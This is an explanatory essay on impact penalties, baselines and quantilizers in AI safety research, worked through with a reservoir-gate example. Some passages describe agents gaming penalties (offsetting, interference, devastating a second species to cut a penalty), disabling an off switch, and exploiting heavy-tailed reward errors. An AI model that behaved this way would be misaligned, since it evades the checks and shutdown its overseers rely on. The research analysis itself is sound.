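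People can also tell the system which features to ignore. Reiss and colleagues describe an early method that learns a representation without the attributes people have labelled as irrelevant. Removing those attributes reduces the dilution, but if someone wrongly labels the fish as irrelevant, the representation will leave out their deaths.

### Maximum, sum and average

A designer has to combine several features to get a single penalty. The table compares three plans for the reservoir. The numbers under each feature show how far that feature ends up from its average, in standard deviations, ignoring direction.

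| Plan | River | Energy | Algae | Fish | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Silt flush | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Overnight shutdown | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The shutdown is the most extreme plan by the maximum, but the flush is the most extreme by the sum and the average. Straight-line distance gives more weight to large single changes, so it also ranks the shutdown as most extreme (6.0, compared with 4.2 for the flush). Without the fish column, the shutdown would be the least extreme plan on all of these measures.

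The sum and the average always rank plans in the same order if the list of features is fixed, but they respond differently when the list grows. Suppose the designer adds 96 temperature sensors that the gate doesn't affect. That day, their readings are 0.8 standard deviations from normal on average, and the largest deviation is 2.7. The averages for the three plans become 0.79, 0.85 and 0.83, so a limit of 1.5 on the average, which used to rule out both the flush and the shutdown, now allows all three plans. The sums become 78.8, 84.8 and 83.2, so a limit of 5 on the sum now rules out every plan, even the usual setting. A limit of 2.5 on the maximum also rules out every plan, because one sensor's reading is 2.7 standard deviations from normal whichever plan is chosen.

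The sum works better if the designer subtracts the penalty from a reward instead of setting a limit. The extra sensors add the same amount to every plan's penalty, so the shutdown's is still 4.4 higher than the usual setting's. With an average, the difference falls from 1.1 to 0.044, so a reward 25 times smaller would be enough to make the program choose the shutdown.

The maximum avoids this kind of dilution, but it depends only on the largest change. Once the program has killed 30 fish, it can let the river rise by up to six standard deviations without further penalty.

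### Counting one change several times

Suppose the designer replaces the single river gauge with five that always give the same reading, and counts each as a feature. The sum for the flush rises from 8 to 20, because the same rise in the river now counts five times, while the sum for the shutdown stays at 6.4. The shutdown's average falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which is below the limit of 1.5. By straight-line distance, the flush is now more extreme than the shutdown, at 7.3 against 6.0, and only the maximum is unchanged for both outcomes.

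Some duplicates are less obvious. A river's level, flow rate and width are different measurements, but they rise and fall together. A designer who records whatever is easy to measure may end up with many features that describe the water and at most one that describes the fish.

Splitting a feature can have the same effect. Suppose the operators count male and female fish separately, the two counts have always moved together, and each has a standard deviation of 2.5. If 15 of each die, both counts fall by six standard deviations, so the fish add 12 to the sum instead of the 6 they would add as a single count. In raw counts, the deaths would add 30 either way.

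Overlapping features make false alarms rarer. If 100 features are 10 independent ones recorded 10 times each, the chance that at least one is beyond three standard deviations is 2.7%, the same as for 10 independent features.

Mahalanobis distance removes most of the double counting of correlated features. If five gauges all read three standard deviations above average, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is 3.1. A single gauge would give 3, and straight-line distance on the five standardised readings would give 6.7.

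But the formula applies the same discount to features that people value separately. Suppose two rare species of fish live in the river, and their numbers have a correlation of 0.9 in the operators' records. If one species falls by six standard deviations and the other stays at its average, the Mahalanobis distance is 13.8. If both fall by six, it is only 6.2, because the two declined together in many of the recorded years. A program that had already devastated one species could therefore reduce its penalty by devastating the other.

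## The choice of baseline

A penalty on change depends on the baseline as well as on how the designer chooses and combines features. After a storm, the river may be metres above its level when the program started work, but exactly where it would have been if the program had never touched the gate.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into a baseline and a deviation measure, which says how far the actual state lies from the baseline. At each step t, the agent receives

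task reward − β × d(s_t ; b_t)

where s_t is the actual state, b_t is the baseline, d is the deviation measure and β is a weight. The paper compares three baselines. In the formulas below, I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵗ(s) is the state after t such steps.

| Baseline | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | b_t = s_0 | The world when the agent began |
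| Inaction | b_t = Iᵗ(s_0) | The world now, if the agent had never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | b_t = I(s_{t−1}) | The world now, if the agent had skipped only its last action |

Suppose the gate is 20% open, the river is at 2.0 metres, and three days of heavy rain are coming. If the gate stays at 20%, the reservoir overflows on the third day, the river reaches 5.0 metres, and the town downstream floods. The program opens the gate to 30% on the first day and leaves it there. This raises the river to 2.3 metres but makes enough room in the reservoir for the storm, so the town stays dry. In the next table, "doing nothing" means leaving the gate where it is, and deviation is the difference in river level.

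| Baseline | Baseline river level, day 3 | Deviation, day 3 | Total over three days | Total if the program never moves the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2.0 m | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Inaction | 5.0 m | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 2.3 m | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The dry town is close to the starting state and far from the inaction baseline. It matches the stepwise baseline exactly, because by the third day the program is leaving the gate alone. Under both inaction baselines, letting the town flood incurs no penalty, so the program will prevent the flood only if the task reward gives it enough reason to.

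### The starting state and interference

Using the starting state as the baseline penalises harmless natural change as well as disasters. It looks best in this table because the change it penalises was a disaster. Suppose instead that the program began work in winter and that melting snow raises the river by a metre every spring. The penalty then grows even if the program does nothing. The program can reduce the penalty by holding the meltwater back, even if the fish need high water to spawn. Researchers call this interference.

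Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With this baseline, most of their penalties led the agent to knock the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change.

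Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues gave a formal test for an incentive to interfere in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). The test removes the task reward, leaving only the reward for low impact. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores higher than the default course of action. In their simplest example, the world moves by default from one state to another and can never return. The agent's reward depends on how easily it could reach a goal state drawn at random. If both states are equally likely to be the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, blocking the change yields about twice as much reward as allowing it. The incentive disappears only if the later state is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal.

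To remedy this, they gave the agent full reward whenever it could reach a goal at least as quickly as it could have after doing nothing. In the sushi world, an agent that computed the reward exactly interfered once per episode without this change and never with it. Agents that estimated the reward with a neural network interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the change and 0.05 times with it. The change did not affect the number of side effects in the other test worlds.

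### Inaction and offsetting

The inaction baseline includes the spring flood and the eaten sushi, so the agent gains nothing by preventing them. But this baseline causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another conveyor-belt world, a vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and removing it earns a reward of 50. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

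The reservoir has the same problem. If the program receives its reward on the third day for keeping the town dry, the baseline is still a river at 5.0 metres. Emptying the reservoir into the town after that would bring the river closer to the baseline.

The 2018 experiments combined each baseline with eight versions of the deviation measure. This table shows how many of the eight led to the unwanted behaviour.

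| Test world and unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: removing the dish | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Vase: putting it back on the belt | 0 | 5, and 1 some of the time | 0 |
| Box: pushing it into a corner for good | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Off switch: disabling it | 0 | 3 | – |

The box results depend only on the deviation measure. In the off-switch world, the switch would stop the agent before it reached its goal. The three penalties that failed there count only losses of options. An agent that disables the switch has more options than one that has been shut down, so these penalties don't penalize disabling it.

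Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each combination, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that most often produced the behaviour they wanted. The failures are therefore not due to a badly chosen weight. But in both conveyor-belt worlds the agent loses no reward through the unwanted behaviour, so even a tiny penalty can change what it does. If putting the vase back took effort, a small enough weight might have prevented offsetting.

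### Stepwise inaction and the open door

The stepwise baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced, removes the incentive for offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent is penalized for the change only once and has no reason to reverse it.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual solution is to compare inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares Iᵏ(s_t) with Iᵏ(b_t) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, usually giving later steps less weight. In the reservoir example, the program's first move is then penalised for preventing the flood. In the first day's rollouts,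 the river two days ahead stands at 2.3 metres with the move and 5.0 metres without it.

Rollouts don't give the agent a reason to repair damage while it still can. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. If a broken vase adds 10 to the penalty, the agent receives that 10 when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes it will do nothing afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds nothing to the penalty. Closing it takes an extra step, and if the deviation measure counts changes in either direction, saving the vase adds another 10. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

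*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post by Krakovna under her forum name, gives a more serious case. A car accelerates on a straight road, and unless it brakes it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, so it has no further reason to brake. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong called this penalty time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. In the door example, the agent wouldn't close the door itself, but it would give up reward for a spring that closes the door automatically, because the vase would then not break in the rollout.

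### Proposed repairs

Whether undoing an effect is good depends on whether the effect was the goal of the task. Saving the vase was the goal in the conveyor-belt world, but opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. Krakovna and colleagues therefore return to the baseline of inaction from the start and use the task reward to make this distinction. Instead of giving a single reward of 50 for removing the vase, the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is intact. If this reward exceeds the penalty for each step, the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

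Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects of the finished state. An agent that earns rewards for as long as the vase is intact also has a reason to avoid being switched off. And some tasks, such as running a reservoir to earn money from electricity every hour, never reach a finished state.

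Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, which shows which events cause which others. The penalty would then discourage the agent from reversing anything that follows from achieving its goal, but let it reverse everything else. This would protect the vase on the belt and still allow the agent to close the door. The method requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal.

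Another option is to change when the inaction starts. Vika proposes restarting it whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the agent earns its 50, the baseline would begin from a world in which the vase is already safe. This works only if rewards are rare and come for real achievements, because a reward for partial progress would also reset the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider restarting the inaction after a fixed period. An agent would have time to close the door behind it, but no incentive to undo things it did long ago, which people may have come to rely on. The designer would have to choose the period, and effects that appear after it ends would not be penalised.

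### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that the baseline should represent a safe policy, which inaction often isn't. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Starting the inaction earlier doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver when the car was already moving. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, warn that an agent with a stepwise baseline may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

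Krakovna and colleagues instead use the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for events it didn't cause. On this view, a baseline in which the town floods is accurate, and the agent's incentive to prevent the flood has to come from the task reward.

This defence works less well when the default is so bad that it hides other harms. In an example from the 2018 paper, a car is on a winding road where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to a particular task. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner suggests training a simpler policy to serve as the default, which would make the baseline a kind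 of base policy.

### What counts as doing nothing

All the inaction formulas assume that one action is the null action, or no-op. The 2018 paper defines it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. For a reservoir, the effect of switching the agent off depends on the engineering. The gate might stay where it is, a spring might close it, or control might pass to the human operators. Suppose that leaving the gate shut throughout the storm would bring the river to 5.3 metres, and that the operators would have opened it to 40%. The table shows the same outcome, in which the town is dry and the river is at 2.3 metres on the third day.

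| Meaning of "nothing" | Inaction: river level | Deviation | Stepwise: river level | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gate stays where it is | 5.0 m | 2.7 | 2.3 m | 0 |
| The gate shuts | 5.3 m | 3.0 | 1.4 m | 0.9 |
| The operators take over | 2.6 m | 0.3 | 2.6 m | 0.3 |

An engineer may choose between the first two rows without noticing. The action "0" shuts the gate if the action space consists of gate positions, but leaves it where it is if the action space consists of changes in position. The program can do exactly the same things with either action space. Similarly, on a steady bend, a steering angle of zero takes the car off the road, while a change of zero in the steering angle keeps it in its lane.

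The last row corresponds to an older definition. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world with one in which nobody ever turned the AI on. If nobody had turned on the gate program, the operators would still be doing its job. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy for agents that can delegate any decision to a human. Its baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates, rather than a state of the world.

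Recent work mostly takes the null action as given. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines its penalty relative to "a distinguished baseline action", a₀. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) prefers the stepwise baseline partly because not acting then incurs no penalty. This exempts whichever action the designer has labelled as null from the penalty, even if that action shuts the gate during a storm.

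The length of a time step also affects the baseline. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second around a bend with a radius of 500 metres, and the null action is to steer straight ahead. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car ends up about 9 millimetres off its path. If a step lasts five seconds, it ends up about 22 metres off. Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline is a harmless drift with the short step and a crash with the long one. With rollouts, the designer has to choose how far ahead to look and how much weight to give each moment.

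### Chaotic environments

Inaction baselines also work poorly in chaotic environments, where small differences grow large. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could alter the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Almost any act then has an enormous impact when measured against a single history without the agent.

Suppose algae bloom in the reservoir on 30% of late-summer days, and which days depends on tiny eddies in the water. A month after any movement of the gate, the blooms fall on different days than in the baseline history. On a given day, the chance that exactly one of the two histories has a bloom is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If another plan stirs up nutrients and raises the share of days with blooms to 50%, the chance of a mismatch rises only to 0.50. A plan that moves the gate without making blooms more frequent therefore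 gets most of the penalty of the harmful plan, while doing nothing gets none.

If the harmless plan earns a task reward of 1 and the harmful one earns 1.3, no weight β makes the harmless plan the best choice. The harmful plan scores highest for any β below 2.6, and above that doing nothing scores highest. Armstrong and Levinstein warn about this kind of jump from doing nothing to causing harm when a designer starts with a high weight and gradually lowers it until the AI does something useful.

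Lindner and colleagues call the pressure to do nothing an inaction incentive. They expect it to be worse for agents that predict the consequences of their actions more accurately. An agent with a crude model of the water wouldn't predict the blooms moving to different days. Describing the world in less detail helps somewhat, but the effects of chaos can still appear in coarse features such as the weather.

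### Comparing probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing what one could predict with and without the AI, instead of comparing two particular histories. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, since any number of trivial events could have swung the election and nobody could have predicted the winner from the menu.

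To define the two sets of probabilities, they imagine that a signal turns the AI on after passing through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. They then describe each possible world by a list V of perhaps billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

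R = max over V of | P(V given X) − P(V given not-X) |

The list must exclude anything that depends directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. If the only measurement is whether the algae bloom on a given day, R is 0 for the harmless plan and 0.2 for the harmful one. The harmless plan now scores highest whenever β is above 1.5.

This formula can fail when the description is very fine. Suppose the world has 1,000 equally likely descriptions without the AI and 1,000 different, equally likely ones with it. The two sets don't overlap, but R is only 0.001 because no single description's probability changes by more than that. Adding up the differences would avoid this. The usual KL divergence isn't an option if the description records whether the AI is on, because the divergence is then infinite.

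Comparing probabilities can also miss harm that comparing individual histories would reveal. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a room where a person has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They want the agent neither to stop the person from breaking the vase nor to break it itself. An agent that always protected the vase from the person, but broke it at random 10% of the time, would leave the probability at 10%. Comparing individual histories would show a difference 18% of the time. They would therefore prefer to hold chance events fixed and compare what happens with and without the agent, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. It may not be possible in a chaotic world, since the agent's actions affect how chance events turn out.

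### Attempts to put this into practice

A 2019 test score for SafeLife comes close to the proposal. SafeLife is a set of simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent adds and removes cells, and small changes can spread chaotically. Wainwright and Eckersley run each world once with the agent and once without it. After the agent finishes, they record 1,000 more states from each run and calculate how often each type of cell appears at each location. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of frequencies. A region that flickers at random in both runs adds little to the score, even if no two states match.

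This replaces probabilities with averages over time from a single run, which is reasonable only if that run visits states about as often as other runs would. The averages are also noisy. In random worlds, two runs without an agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Wainwright and Eckersley intend the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to pass the test without learning to avoid side effects in general.

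In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities in the way Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed, and none appears to have done so since. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals, partly does this. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied it in SafeLife. The penalty compares the expected values of acting and not acting, so it averages over chance instead of following one history. But two very different sets of possible futures can have the same expected value, and the penalty then treats them as the same.

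## Measuring extremity by improbability under a reference distribution

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal compares what is probable with and without the AI, so a designer still has to decide what "without the AI" means. The designer can avoid that decision by comparing the agent's choices with a reference distribution, such as the operators' past gate settings.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor designed an agent on this principle and called it a quantilizer. MIRI, the research institute where she worked, reprinted her abstract in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). The abstract gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

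A maximiser takes the action with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their total probability under the reference distribution reaches a fraction q. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the reference distribution describes what the operators do, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the best-scoring tenth of their actions, and one with q = 1 imitates them. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, points out that lowering q makes the quantilizer more effective and riskier.

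Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the reference distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Q(a) is P(a)/q for the actions it keeps and 0 for the rest. (If an action falls across the cut-off, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) Q(a) is therefore never more than P(a)/q. If c(a) is a cost that the score leaves out, and it is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) · c(a)

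so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the operators.

Suppose that on one day in 1,000 an operator opens the gate so abruptly that all 100 fish in the river die, and that this action also produces the highest score. The operators' expected loss is 0.1 fish per day. A maximiser would open the gate abruptly and lose all 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so with a probability of 1 in 100, so its expected loss is 1 fish per day.

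The bound can fail if some costs are negative. Suppose half of the operators' actions have an unrecorded cost of 1, the other half have an unrecorded benefit of 1, and the costly half score higher. The operators' average cost is 0, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only costly actions and has an average cost of 1. The designer can restore the bound by adding 1 to every cost, which makes the operators' average 1 and the quantilizer's 2. The guarantee therefore depends on where the designer puts zero on the cost scale. If the possible benefits have no upper limit, the designer can't make every cost nonnegative by adding a constant.

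Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best choice for designers who know very little about the cost. *Explained Simply* describes them as knowing only that the expected cost of the base policy, here the operators' own, is bounded. Suppose that bound is 1. All of the expected cost might come from a single action a, which would then cost 1/P(a). To keep the expected cost at or below k whichever action that is, a policy can take each action at most k times as often as the operators do. The highest-scoring policy within this limit starts with the best action and raises each in turn to k times its usual probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/k.

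A quantilizer is easy to approximate. The agent draws N actions from the reference distribution and takes the best. Each draw produces action a with probability P(a), so the chance that a appears is at most N × P(a), and the cost bound holds with N in place of 1/q. With N = 10, the chosen action is in the best tenth of the reference distribution 65% of the time. The method takes a lot of computation when N has to be in the millions. The wiki entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter called how to train one an open problem.

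### Relabelling and rounding

Neither the definition nor the proof uses a distance between actions. An engineer can record the gate setting as a percentage, a logarithm or a randomly chosen code word, and the quantilizer will behave the same as long as every action keeps its probability and score. The quantilizer also uses only the order of the scores, so replacing each score with its logarithm has no effect.

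Merging actions takes more care. Suppose the designer rounds settings to the nearest 10%, so that "40%" covers everything from 35% to 45%. After heavy rain, any setting above 42⅔% floods the fields, and when the operators choose a setting between 35% and 45%, it is above 42⅔% 1% of the time. If the quantilizer selects "40%", the program has to turn that label into an actual setting. If the program draws one from the operators' choices within the range, the bound still holds for actual settings. If it always uses 44%, the fields flood every time the quantilizer selects "40%". The bound on how often the quantilizer selects "40%" is still correct, but it doesn't limit the flooding to 1/q times the operators' rate.

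### What "uniform" means

A designer with no records might treat all options as equally likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), in one definition, gives a quantilizer a uniform reference distribution over the available outcomes. If the options are a finite list, the probabilities depend on how someone wrote the list. If the reservoir program has 101 commands, one for each whole-number setting, then fully open has a probability of 1/101. Adding "open fully" and "maximum" as two more commands for that setting raises its probability to 3/103.

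With a continuous quantity, the designer has to decide which variable to spread the probability evenly over. Reiff (2025), in *The Cube Factory Paradox*, traces the standard example to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). In the version in *Bertrand's Paradox*, a factory makes cubes, and we know only that their sides are between 0 and 1. If every length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than 0.5. But if every face area between 0 and 1 is equally likely, only a quarter of the cubes have sides that short, because a side of 0.5 gives a face area of 0.25.

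Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses a cube. Larger cubes score higher, but cubes with sides longer than 0.99 jam the machine that packs them.

| Uniform in | Chance of a side below 0.5 | Side at which the top tenth starts | Chance that the quantilizer jams the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | 50% | 0.900 | 10% |
| Face area | 25% | 0.949 | 19.9% |
| Volume | 12.5% | 0.965 | 29.7% |

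In every row, the quantilizer makes a jam ten times as likely as the reference distribution does, so the bound is correct. Converting the cubes' lengths to volumes also changes nothing if the probabilities are carried along. The volumes are then no longer uniform, and the top tenth still starts at a side of 0.900. The rows differ because each designer started from a different distribution and called it uniform.

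Van Fraassen's puzzle descends from work by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. *Bertrand paradox (probability)* describes his best-known example, in which we want the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

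The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that only one answer remains if we require that rotating, enlarging or moving the circle makes no difference. Alon Drory replied that those same symmetries can produce all three answers, according to R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015). According to *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space*, nobody has proved that a consistent rule for assigning equal probabilities exists or that none can. Records of what operators did are therefore a sounder basis for a reservoir's reference distribution than an appeal to symmetry.

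### One choice or many

Even with good records, the designer has to decide what counts as one action. Suppose shutting the gate scores highest because it saves water. The fish survive a night or two with the gate shut but die if it stays shut for three nights in a row. The operators shut it on 5% of nights, independently of what they did the night before, so the chance that they shut it on three particular nights is 0.000125.

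A program that applies q = 0.1 separately each night shuts the gate on half of all nights. The probability that it shuts the gate on all three nights is 0.125, which is 1,000 times the operators' figure. A program that ranks whole three-night plans and applies q = 0.1 once can raise that probability to at most 0.00125.

Over ten steps, selecting separately at each step can make a particular course of action 10¹⁰ times as likely, while selecting among whole plans can make it only 10 times as likely. If the operators would take each step of a plan with probability 0.1, they would carry out the whole plan once in ten billion attempts, but a program that selects at each step could carry it out every time.

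The designer could use a larger q at each step. Ten steps with q = 0.79 allow a total factor of about 10. But the number of steps depends on the action space. The spring flush was one action when the program had a command for it and 4,320 actions when the program set the gate every minute. With minute-by-minute settings, q would have to be 0.9995 at each step to keep the total factor at 10.

Selecting at each step does no extra harm if the harms from each step add up. If each night's harm depends only on that night's setting, and the operators choose each night independently, then the expected harm is at most ten times theirs, both each night and in total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under a similar assumption, that harms are independent, and gives an algorithm that computes the resulting policy in a reasonable time. The three fish-killing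 nights would violate the independence assumption, because no single night causes the damage.

### Rare actions with enormous rewards

A quantilizer limits the factor by which any action's probability can rise. A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of that factor, which is a weaker restriction. The KL divergence of a quantilizer from its reference distribution is ln(1/q), or 2.30 when q is 0.1. Another policy with the same divergence could make some very rare action a billion times as likely, as long as it took that action rarely enough.

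*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. Whether a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying close to the base policy depends on whether that reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. If it is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as we like.

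To construct one, they choose a large reward t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of the rewards on either side of t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

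If the reward follows a Pareto distribution and exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, the average reward is 2. The table shows three policies built this way.

| t | Chance of exceeding t, base policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Average reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 22 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 22 | 0.00015 | 100 |
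| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 2,002 | 0.020 | 1,000,000 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have an average reward of only 6.3, because it can't make any outcome more than ten times as likely. The chi-squared divergence is large for all three policies, but it too would shrink towards zero with a heavier tail, such as 1/t^1.5.

If the heavy tail comes from errors and the true value is light-tailed, the average true value under such a policy stays close to what the base policy already achieved. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In their theorems, "catastrophic" means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it makes things worse. They add that the problem also affects a KL penalty on the states an agent reaches, one of the remedies Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

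Quantilizers still have this problem to some degree, because a smaller q selects more strictly on the reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to the base policy's level as selection gets ever stricter. Under those conditions, a quantilizer with a very small q would gain almost nothing over the base policy, and its bound on hidden costs, 1/q times the operators' costs, would be very loose.

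Light tails give better results. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit. Independence matters here. In one of their examples, the true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Strict selection on the sum then picks almost only cases with large errors, whose true value is at most 1. (The paper gives the limiting average as 0, but it should be 1, because within that range the cases with higher true value need less error to pass the threshold.)

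### The scale of the reward

Whether a reward has a heavy tail depends on the scale used to measure it. If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², its natural logarithm exceeds s with probability e^(−2s), which is a light, exponential tail. The reward and its logarithm rank all actions in the same order. But the first policy in the table, which raised the average reward from 2 to 22, raises the average logarithm only from 0.50 to 0.57. Its KL divergence is 0.082 on both scales.

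A KL penalty therefore produces different behaviour on the two scales, whereas a quantilizer would make the same choices on either. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence. This policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the original Pareto reward, these products add up to infinity for every β, so no best policy exists. With the logarithm as the reward and β = 1, the best policy exceeds t on the original scale with probability 1/t. Its KL divergence is 0.31, but its average reward on the original scale is still infinite.

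Kwa and colleagues discuss when it is wise to rescale a reward. Designers of agents for Atari games clip changes in the score to between −1 and 1, apparently without bad effects. But an agent that trades shares should be rewarded according to its profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If its designer clipped the reward, the agent would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

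To find out whether existing reward models are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens with two of them, a small model and Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's rewards for the chatbot's texts. Starling's rewards for random tokens included an outlier, and it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. The rewards from a single model can thus seem to have a different tail when the reference distribution changes. Kwa and colleagues rely more on the results for the chatbot's texts, because a chatbot is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

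Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring texts. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms) and gain only about 0.026 in reward. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in that model, but the search covered a tiny share of more than 10^2,000 possible texts. Light tails also don't make a reward model safe. In earlier work by Gao and colleagues, optimising hard against reward models made the results worse. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on the true value.

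### A reference distribution learned from examples

A language model's base policy is usually a model that learned to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can be close to this model without being close to the people it imitates.

Suppose the reservoir's operators never open the gate at night, but a model trained on their records gives this a probability of 1% because the records cover too few nights to rule it out. The operators' KL divergence from the model is only 0.01. If the program behaves exactly like the model, its divergence from the model is 0, but its divergence from the operators is infinite. A quantilizer that uses the model as its base distribution has the same problem. With q = 0.1, it could open the gate at night 10% of the time, and the bound on its expected cost would be ten times the model's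 expected cost, which could be much higher than the operators'.

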